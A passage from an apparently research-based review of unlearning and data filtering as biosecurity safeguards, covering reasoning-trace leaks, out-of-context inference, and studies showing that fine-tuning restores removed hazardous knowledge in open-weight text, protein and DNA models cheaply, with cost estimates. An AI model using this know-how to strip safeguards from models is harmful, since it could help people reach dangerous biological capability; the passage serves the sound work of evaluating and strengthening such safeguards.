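Maccoby and Wang's alternative, REDaCT, intervenes while the model is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. A small classifier reads the reasoning trace one sentence at a time. When a sentence reveals forgotten information, the system cuts the trace there and inserts a short sequence of numbers, which the researchers had trained to steer the model towards saying that it doesn't know. The model then continues its answer. In the main tests, no forgotten facts appeared in the final answers and almost none in the traces. The model always declined coherently, and the quality of its other answers hardly changed (0.77 to 0.79).

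REDaCT also worked on indirect questions that combined several forgotten facts, but Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that it may miss a leak spread over several sentences. This is a serious limitation in biology, where advice on a failed experiment could be harmful as a whole even if no single sentence looks hazardous. The method is closer to a deployment classifier than to removal, and has the same weakness in open-weight models. Other methods for reasoning models, including *CiPO* (2026) and *GUARD* (2026), train the model itself.

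### Whether a leaking trace proves that the model remembers

In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, published in May 2026, Li, Fan and Zhuang question how researchers interpret leaks. They trained a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to memorise the biographies of 60 invented authors and restate them in its reasoning trace. Each biography contained a distinctive phrase. They then applied NPO to the final answers only.

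The model was given the first six tokens of each phrase. After unlearning, 60% of final answers contained the full phrase, down from 100%, but 83% of the reasoning traces still did. The unlearning had never penalised the trace, so the model might have been following the format it had learned. The 23-point gap therefore may not measure information that the weights still held but the answers no longer revealed.

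Li, Fan and Zhuang then replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence and left the weights unchanged. The share of answers containing the phrase fell from 60% to 37%. When they repeated the experiment from a different random starting point, replacing the trace instead raised the share to 100%. With another model, the software often couldn't find where the trace ended, and it reported a leak in only 8% of traces although every final answer contained the phrase. The researchers conclude that a gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights.

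The audit shows that small changes in format can greatly affect measurements of leakage, but it doesn't directly refute Wang and colleagues, who studied RMU and had a language model judge the content of each trace instead of searching for exact phrases. The audit's conclusion matters more for privacy than for misuse, because a hazardous fact is equally useful to someone seeking help with a weapon whether the trace reflects deep memory or a habit of format. However, a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is safe if a different format would bring the fact out.

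### Leaking facts or losing skill

Together, these experiments suggest that unlearning that targets facts and final answers can leave the facts in the reasoning, while stronger unlearning removes them from the reasoning too but damages the general skill that makes the model useful. *ShadowBench* is the clearest example, since the leaks stopped only when the model broke down. NPO's zero scores and the results of R²MU without its mathematics term show how severe the damage can be.

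Full R²MU eliminated the leaks that Wang and colleagues measured while keeping the larger model within about three points of its original scores on the mathematics and science tests. A developer can apparently preserve a skill by including examples of it in the retain set. But the developer has to know in advance which skills matter and test each one, and a skill nobody thought to include may disappear unnoticed.

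To limit biological risk, a model would ideally lose skill only where it is dangerous. In the *k* × *r* example, the developer would want *r* to fall for virology and stay the same for everything else.

### Troubleshooting in one domain

Nobody seems to have designed an unlearning method for that purpose, and none of these experiments measured troubleshooting in biology.

RMU may achieve something like it by accident. It scrambles the model's activations whenever the text resembles the forget set, regardless of what the user wants. An RMU model asked why a virology experiment had failed would probably write gibberish, as it does when asked for a hazardous fact. The collapse of Zephyr-7B's introductory virology score is consistent with this. Premise 3 would then be false for virology while the suppression lasted, even if the model still had the underlying skill. But the model could probably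 still help with problems that look the same in harmless work, such as a contaminated cell culture, because descriptions of them needn't resemble the forget set.

Targeting the skill directly would require a forget set of troubleshooting in hazardous virology and a retain set of similar troubleshooting in harmless biology. Someone would first have to write the hazardous examples, which would be dangerous to publish. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) acknowledges that its approach can remove only capabilities that a dataset captures, and leaves to future work how to remove one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it. The forget and retain sets would also be very similar. Li and colleagues had this problem with facts, when biology papers in the retain set undid part of the unlearning. It should be worse for a skill that works in much the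 same way in both domains.

Barez and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubt. They argue that a fact tends to occupy a limited part of a model, whereas a capability combines many pieces of knowledge and is spread more widely through the weights. Harmful capabilities can even arise from combinations of harmless knowledge, leaving no particular piece to remove.

R²MU comes closest to what is needed, because it already targets reasoning about hazardous text while protecting mathematical reasoning. The reasoning traces it trains a model to forget were generated by prompting a model with pieces of scientific papers, so they probably contain more explanation than diagnosis. Wang and colleagues have published their code, so another team could replace the mathematics solutions with examples of harmless laboratory troubleshooting. Testing the resulting model on troubleshooting in both virology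 and harmless biology would show whether unlearning can separate the two.

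## Whether a model can infer what was left out

Even removing exactly the right facts would protect little if the model could work them out again. Under premise 4, missing facts can return through inference, further training or a search, and only inference needs no outside help. A model might learn a fact from fragments that the filter missed, piece it together during training from hints spread over many documents, or derive it step by step when someone asks.

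### Fragments the filter missed

GPT-2 picked up some French from fragments in English web pages. Rathi and Radford quote one, in which an English speaker announces a French saying and then gives it. A model can learn a little French from such a sentence, and because all French follows the same grammar, scattered examples reinforce one another in a way that isolated facts don't.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a similar case with a much larger model. They trained the model, which has 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931 and filtered out documents with anachronistic wording, but some later text got through. An earlier, smaller version could state that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and name several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

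Nobody could deduce the title of the Agricultural Adjustment Act from books of the 1920s, so the model's training data must have mentioned it. However, the model dated both that act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed them in 1933. A person relying on a laboratory procedure with errors like these would probably fail.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned even less from the text their filter missed. Their best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels it was meant to reproduce, so some medical text presumably stayed in the training data. When a prompt contained medical words, the models could produce other medical words but almost always misused them. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models were small, and a larger model might learn more from the same remaining text.

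The risk also depends on how many documents state a fact. In one test, O'Brien's word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. If each document independently had a 2% chance of slipping through, a fact stated in 1,000 documents would survive in about 20, while a fact stated in only three would disappear 94% of the time. Filtering should therefore work best on rare facts, which are also the ones people would struggle to find without a model. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a rare fact may appear only in documents with unusual wording, which a word list is more likely to miss.

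### Connecting the dots

A model may also infer a fact that no document states. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer by Evans (2026), defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the text the model is processing. For example, a model can name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born without writing anything down first, presumably by combining two facts internally.

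A developer might filter out every statement of a dangerous fact but leave indirect evidence of it in thousands of harmless documents, and a model might infer the fact from them during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such evidence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each contained a small piece of evidence about a hidden fact. They then asked the models about the fact without including any of the evidence in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning.

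The table describes the five tasks and how GPT-3.5 did on them.

| Task | Training documents | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a code-named city and known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of code-named coins | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but estimates separated a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 models |
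| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of code-named arithmetic functions | What each function does | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions without names | Which two functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

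In the locations task, the researchers gave five cities random labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. A document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single document would reveal the answer, and added some error to the distances. After training on about 5,000 examples for each city, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris. It could also use that knowledge to choose between the city's typical food and dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right food an average probability of 57%.

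The coins task shows that a model can combine evidence from many documents. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips, and each training document contained only one or a few. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in its prompt than when they fine-tuned it. They conclude that the model probably inferred the hidden facts during training.

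The effect was unreliable, especially when a task required combining several inferred facts. On questions that applied one inferred function to the result of another, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both, but the two models may differ in more than size. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models at the time were unlikely to infer anything relevant to safety in this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning.

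### What later experiments found

The effect hasn't always appeared in newer models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the locations and functions tasks on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When they fine-tuned all the model's layers with a common method that needs little compute, it showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. Fine-tuning a single layer worked much better on the functions task and somewhat better on locations. They suspect that training every layer made the model memorise the examples.

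The single layer had mostly learned to add a vector to the model's activations, and this vector pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The researchers hypothesize that Gemma already had an internal representation of the concept, and that fine-tuning only steered the model toward it.

If so, the original experiment is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris before it saw City 50337, so it only had to work out that the new label referred to a familiar place. A model trained on filtered data may have no representation of the hazardous fact to draw on. But models can sometimes combine familiar parts in new ways. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could identify functions such as *x* + 883, which it had probably seldom seen defined, because it already knew how to add. A missing fact that only links two things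 the model knows well is therefore easier to infer than a measurement with nothing similar in the remaining text.

Troubleshooting often means reasoning from observations to the cause that best explains them. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this kind of inference in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They trained both models on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always answered in German, one always gave the wrong yes-or-no answer, and one used words beginning with vowels. The researchers then gave each model sample conversations and asked it which chatbot it was.

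The models mostly failed. GPT-4o recognised the German-speaking chatbot, but it became less likely to name the vowel chatbot after seeing examples of that chatbot's answers. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at connecting it to the right name. These are poor results on tasks much simpler than diagnosing a failed experiment, although the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and doing so might have helped them.

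In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned in training that *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* could conclude that *a* < *c*. The models' performance depended on the complexity of the task. Recent models seem better at combining facts they know. Evans notes that GPT-3, which researchers used in some of the first experiments, was much weaker at this. Evans also cites Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 work on models that can combine two or three facts without writing down the steps.

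Developers can also remove some of the hints. Rathi and Radford point out that loss masking leaves medical words in the text, so a model may still learn something about them from context, whereas token removal doesn't allow this.

### Deriving a fact on request

A reasoning model can try to work out a missing fact when someone needs it, even if it didn't infer the fact during training. The argument that it will succeed is that people discovered every known fact of biology without having read it first, so a sufficiently good reasoner with the rest of science available should be able to rediscover a missing one. The online commenter who thought a model might reinvent a bomb from general physics and chemistry made a version of this argument.

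Computer science offers a harmless way to test whether a model can infer missing knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to make three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. They then gave each model a programming problem that called for the forgotten algorithm. The model could run its code, see whether it passed the tests and try again, with feedback from a copy of itself. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm without hints.

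Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rates as easier, and the models recovered none of the six that it rates as harder. The two reasoning models succeeded in 30% and 35% of their attempts, compared with 7% for a model without reasoning training. That model was also weaker at mathematics before the unlearning, so reasoning training may not explain the whole difference.

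Hints helped a great deal. A general hint about the approach raised the reasoning models' success rates to about 40%, and a step-by-step explanation raised them to about 73%. The models could evidently carry out many ideas they couldn't come up with themselves. Better feedback didn't have the same effect. Feedback from a much stronger model raised one reasoning model's success rate from 21% without feedback to 37%, but the model still recovered only half of the algorithms.

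Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as rough upper limits on the models' ability to reinvent the algorithms, because unlearning may have left some memory of them. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and only prevented the models from writing an algorithm's name, success fell by 23 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models had been relying on recall.

The rates could also be too low if unlearning damaged the models' reasoning. One of the two reasoning models fell from an average of 82% to 68% on a mathematics competition. The other lost only about four points and still failed on half of the algorithms, so damage probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Larger models would presumably recover more of the algorithms.

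A stricter test would remove more than the algorithm itself. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes making a model forget a result together with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase, intermediate result and chain of reasoning that leads to it. If the model then derived the result from what remained, it would have had to work out the intermediate steps too. Filters for hazardous biology usually remove less, leaving most of the neighbouring science in place. Yang suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms, because a computer can check the answers, and leaves biology for later.

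### Facts that someone has to measure

Biology is harder to rediscover by reasoning because much of it consists of measurements. Suppose a filter has removed every document about an enzyme, and someone wants to know the temperature at which it works fastest. A model trained on general chemistry and biology can deduce that the enzyme works faster as it warms, until heat damages it. If the enzyme comes from a bacterium that lives in hot springs, the model can also infer that the best temperature is probably fairly high. But the exact temperature depends on details of the protein, and any estimate of it remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

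Good reasoning can still save a lot of work. Suppose the best temperature lies between 20°C and 100°C, and the person wants to narrow it to a ten-degree range. Testing every five degrees from 25°C to 95°C takes 15 measurements. Someone who realises that there is a single peak can test two temperatures, discard the part of the range that can't contain the peak, and repeat. This takes six measurements if each is accurate. Three measurements are enough if the model correctly infers from the bacterium's habitat that the peak lies between 55°C and 75°C, and none are needed if the model has read the published value.

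A good reasoner therefore does need fewer experiments, which weakens the case for filtering. Someone who would give up on a project that took 15 measurements might finish it if it took only three. Where software can predict a property accurately, they may not need to measure it at all.

But somebody still has to do the remaining experiments. An unfiltered model could have answered the question in a sentence, whereas the filtered model leaves its user with more laboratory work, which is a serious obstacle for a novice. In Active Site's trial, only about one participant in 20 completed the core tasks, even though the methods had long been published. A novice whose measurements make no sense may also be unable to tell whether the model's hypothesis was wrong or the experiment failed. A trained biologist with a working laboratory can make much better use of a good hypothesis, as OpenAI's experiment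 with GPT-5 showed, so filtering should hold back novices more than experts.

Tacit knowledge is a separate obstacle. A model can't deduce much of it from text, but a filter can't remove it either.

### Whether better models will fill the gaps

Evidence is mixed on whether filtering becomes less effective as models improve. A decline would make sense because a model that generalises better can infer a missing fact from less evidence, and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots* is consistent with this. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

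A filtered model can improve with size and still fall further behind an unfiltered one. Levine and colleagues gave their historical models, trained on text written before digital computers existed, a few sample Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Larger historical models did better but remained far behind modern models of the same design. The historical models' only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the samples. In one case, a model wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign.

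Neither trend is strong evidence about today's most capable reasoning models. Rathi and Radford's models were small and had no reasoning training, and removing all of medicine would have also removed most of the relevant hints, which a narrow filter for hazardous biology would not do. *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, gave models thousands of tidy hints about each hidden fact, whereas hints in ordinary training text are rarer and mixed with irrelevant material.

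Models trained only on historical text can't settle the question either, because the supply of that text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion words and word fragments, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A company that trains frontier models could run a more relevant test without handling anything dangerous. It could remove the measured properties of a few hundred ordinary enzymes from its training data, train a reasoning model on the rest, and see how closely the model's predictions match the published values.

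## Restoring removed knowledge by further training

A person who has the missing facts in writing doesn't need a model to infer them. If the model has open weights, anyone who downloads it can train it further on the kind of text the developer removed or suppressed. Researchers measure how much of this training a safeguard withstands by counting tokens of text or training steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of text. Researchers usually count the knowledge as restored when the model performs as well as one that never had the safeguard.

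### Why unlearned knowledge returns so easily

Most unlearned models regain the removed knowledge after very little training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied NPO, which trains a model to avoid the text in the forget set, to Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to 26%, about the same as guessing. Training on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%, close to the 63.7% that Li and colleagues had measured for the same model before any unlearning.

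Sixty samples could hardly teach that much biology. The guessing formula estimates that the share of questions the model could answer without guessing rose from about 1% to about half, so each sample would have had to teach it around ten of the 1,273 answers. Far more likely, the model had kept most of the answers, NPO had only stopped it from giving them, and a little training on the subject removed that block for all of them at once.

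Suppressed knowledge can even return when the new training contains none of it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the pictures the classifiers were meant to remember raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same training, so the other classifiers can't have learned the answers from it.

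Language models don't always behave this way. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, the unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on one of the WMDP subjects, biology or cybersecurity, brought back forgotten knowledge of the other. But for some models in that study, training on unrelated text restored nothing.

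*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that a model can retain knowledge that no longer appears in its output. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical output, even on Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

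A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, was about as slow to learn Korean as that model. All three models had given nearly the same output, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. The result was the same when the forgotten skills were multiplication and division. A model's answers after unlearning are therefore a poor guide to how long the unlearning will last.

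Some relearning experiments do teach the model new things, as Feng and colleagues warned. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers took models that had been through several well-known unlearning methods, trained them on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, and tested them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. But they let training continue until accuracy passed 60%, whereas the original model had scored only 51%. A model that passed 60% must have learned some new biology, or at least become better at this kind of exam.

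### Making unlearning last

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy, which is to keep the unlearned model's behaviour and discard its weights. A developer can unlearn a subject in the usual way and then train a fresh model to imitate the result, a process called distillation. Lee and colleagues also devised a cheaper version that only partly erases the old weights:

θ<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α) θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβ*N*,

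where *N* is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. At α = 0, the model keeps its old weights, hidden knowledge included. At α = 1, nothing of them remains. Higher values erase more, but the damaged model then needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

At its strongest setting, this method withstood further training as well as perfect filtering did on the Korean and arithmetic tasks, and used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to check all of it. The method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. But O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

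Durable unlearning of this kind therefore takes most of the compute that retraining would, and saving that compute was the main reason to use unlearning. It is more worthwhile for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, since unlearning the subject first adds little compute.

Other methods aim to make unlearning durable with less compute. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning lasted longer when it had moved the weights further from their original values, and designed methods that move them further. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, after further training on the same number of samples, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 63% with ordinary NPO and 36% with a hardened form of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had nearly the same accuracy after unlearning, and found that further training recovered less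 knowledge when the paper's method had been added.

Claims that a safeguard is durable call for caution, because a team that fails to break its own safeguard has shown only that its own attempts didn't work. For example, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of further training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams later found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in general.

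### How long filtering lasts

A filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so further training has to teach it the facts. To see how long this takes, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the papers that WMDP's designers had collected. Two passes through the collection took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier attempts to elicit hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters had lasted 8 to 3,000 steps.

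The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with circuit breaking. Training on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. So a company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents won't accidentally restore its knowledge of hazardous biology, at least if those documents contain none.

O'Brien and colleagues say that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training, while Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. On either description of this result, filtering gives limited protection. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining text.

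Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medicine as the forget domain. They trained their largest models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an unfiltered model treated with RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. This result is the basis of their claim that filtering is about ten times more robust than unlearning. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model.

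In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to add to the protection that filtering gives. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, as Rathi and Radford had. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table compares how much training on medical papers each safeguard withstood.

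| Safeguard | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters (RMU = 1) | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.0 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 1 | not tested |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | not tested | 0.15 million tokens |
| Loss masking | 3 | not tested |
| Token removal | 13 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | not tested | 2.09 million tokens |

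Adding suppression during pretraining made the removed knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did. The advantage was only threefold in Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, so it may be even larger in models of commercial size. The suppressed model was somewhat worse at biology than the model with filtering alone, but hardly worse at predicting general text.

The absolute numbers in the last column are small. One hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. O'Brien's filtered models withstood further training on about 3,000 times as much.

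The difference probably comes mostly from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, counted a model as restored when it could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. But they had pretrained all their models on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered one had little training on the style of medical papers. A filtered model could catch up by learning how such papers are worded, without learning many facts.

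O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with exam questions, where a familiar writing style helps much less. Suppression during pretraining also looked less impressive on exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models and tested them on medical questions, the suppressed models ended up no worse at medicine than the token-filtered ones. The twentyfold figure therefore reflects how quickly a model learns to predict medical prose more than how quickly it learns medicine.

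### What resistance costs an attacker

An attack of ten thousand steps is long by the standards of earlier research, but it is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run would take about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, and conclude that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Training each of O'Brien's models took about 15,600 chip-hours on a slightly older chip, so an attacker could spend well under a thousandth of what the developer spent.

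O'Brien and colleagues largely agree, acknowledging that anyone able to run 100 steps of training almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands. But they argue that the main obstacle is getting good training data. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, and a collection of truly hazardous text could be much harder to assemble.

The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because it covers all the WMDP datasets and the exams built on them, including cybersecurity and chemistry. An attacker needs only the training text, not the 3,668 expert-checked questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the text might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even that may be too high for published material, such as the 24,453 scientific papers used in their attack, because the attacker mostly has to find the right papers and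 discard the rest.

Restoring the removed knowledge is harder than the dollar figure suggests, though, because selecting the right papers takes knowledge of the subject. A novice would have to learn a good deal of the removed biology to know which papers matter. An expert could choose well but has less need of the restored model. If the important facts are unpublished, neither has anything to train the model on.

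The reply is weaker if one person can restore a model for everybody. Someone who restores an open-weight model can publish it, and a novice can then download it for free. The person who restores it needn't intend any harm, because a virologist might want a model that knows virology. So the protection depends on how hard restoration is for the most capable person willing to share the result, who may have far more expertise than the typical attacker.

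Data can be a much bigger obstacle than computing power when nobody has collected it yet. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that training it could now cost as little as $50,000, but it learned from a public database of protein structures that took decades and about $12 billion to build. Once the database was public, anyone could train on it without paying to build it again.

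The evidence doesn't settle how much the need to collect training data would hinder someone trying to restore a filtered language model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a hazardous dataset affects what a model learns from it. Researchers could test this by giving teams with different levels of biological training the same fixed budget to collect text on a harmless specialty, then comparing how much of it a filtered model relearns from each collection.

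### Protein models, where the data is public

For models of biological sequences, the missing data is usually easy to get. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and public databases hold tens of millions of these strings. Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 49 million proteins. Their filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.1% of the data) to removing all viral proteins and anything similar (4.8%). They then tested how well the models could fill in hidden amino acids, predict how mutations affect a protein, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

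Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. The score for mutation prediction measures how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore reduced the benefit of greater size on viral proteins and had little effect on it for other proteins, which is what a filter should achieve.

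The effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's decline in filling in hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. For some other families, mutation prediction hardly changed, either because unfiltered models weren't good at those viruses or because the filtered model learned enough from other organisms' proteins.

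The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. The table shows the computation needed, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The dollar figures are based on the study's assumed chip speed and price of $4 an hour.

| Parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
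| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 (under $0.15) | under 0.15 (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 ($1 to $1.50) | under 0.15 (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 ($14 to $15) | 0.6 to 1.2 ($2 to $4) |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 ($47 to $79) | 4.8 to 7.1 ($16 to $23) |

The first column of costs is for a group of mostly viruses that infect bacteria. Knowledge of proteins from dangerous pathogens on official control lists was cheaper to restore, at about a third of the cost in the 650-million-parameter model. Restoring the knowledge only slightly worsened the models' performance on other proteins.

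Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost, which rises with model size, could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But the 3-billion-parameter model needs about four times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter one, which could account for all of the increase in cost between them. If cost rose only in proportion to size from there, restoring a model ten times larger would still cost less than $1,000.

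Training on harmless data recovered part of the lost ability, unlike in O'Brien's experiment. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed only 33% of the gap. The comparison with O'Brien's Wikipedia test isn't exact, because the non-viral measurements trained the model on the same task it was tested on. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

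Removing some viral families from the training data mostly affected performance on those families and left the others alone, so the models seemed to need data from a family to handle it well. Maiwald and colleagues see this as a good sign for controls on data. They still conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the hazardous data. Their results come from a single design and one training run for each model, and they stress that the tests measure skill with viral proteins, which nobody has yet related to the ability to cause harm.

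### Evo 2

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions about Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences. Its developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that others can train such a model on the excluded data as long as that data remains online.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human viruses. It became much better at predicting those genomes, but on 12 others it did not do significantly better than a control version trained on viruses of bacteria. They also tested how well it predicted which mutations would help a virus it had not been trained on to evade antibodies. It scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model did no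 better than guessing, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so we can't tell from this study what share of the lost ability came back.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether further training on some viruses improved Evo 2's predictions for related viruses left out of that training. They trained the model on all but one species of a viral genus. Within an hour on one chip, it predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they left out a whole genus, much longer training improved predictions slightly in one viral family and not significantly in another. An attacker therefore wouldn't need data on every species, but would need data on close relatives of the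 target species.

About 29 chip-hours of training raised Evo 2's agreement with laboratory measurements of viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. Wei and colleagues also got 0.159 without further training, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activations. They conclude that the filtered model already held much of the relevant information. But some of the agreement must have come from the 5,600 laboratory measurements used for the fitting, because the same procedure achieved about two thirds as much agreement with Llama, a text model not trained on DNA sequences.

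All these scores are low. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, says that Evo 2's predictions are far too weak for reliable misuse. The experiments are better evidence that filters on public sequence data don't last than that the restored model is dangerous.

Restoring removed knowledge is also taking less skill. Righetti and colleagues report that an AI engineer with no background in biology, working with a coding agent, largely reproduced Black's result in a weekend for about $760. If agents can do most of the technical work, the need for training skill will protect filtered models less and less, and their protection will depend more on the need for data.

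### Why sequence models are a different case

Protein and DNA models can regain removed knowledge with little further training, but this is only weak evidence that filtered language models would too. Sequence databases label each entry with the organism it came from, so an attacker can find the missing data as easily as the developer removed it, whereas hazardous facts in prose have no such labels. Related viruses also have similar sequences, so a model can learn about one species from others. If a laboratory finding appears in just two papers, there may be no similar findings from which a model could learn it.

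Protein and DNA models assign probabilities to sequences, and a person or another program has to decide which sequences to score and what to do with the result. The models also can't reason about a project, for example by suggesting why an experiment failed or putting the steps of a plan in order. Filtering can make such a model worse at predicting viral mutations, and further training can improve it again, but neither result is evidence about whether troubleshooting is a general skill.

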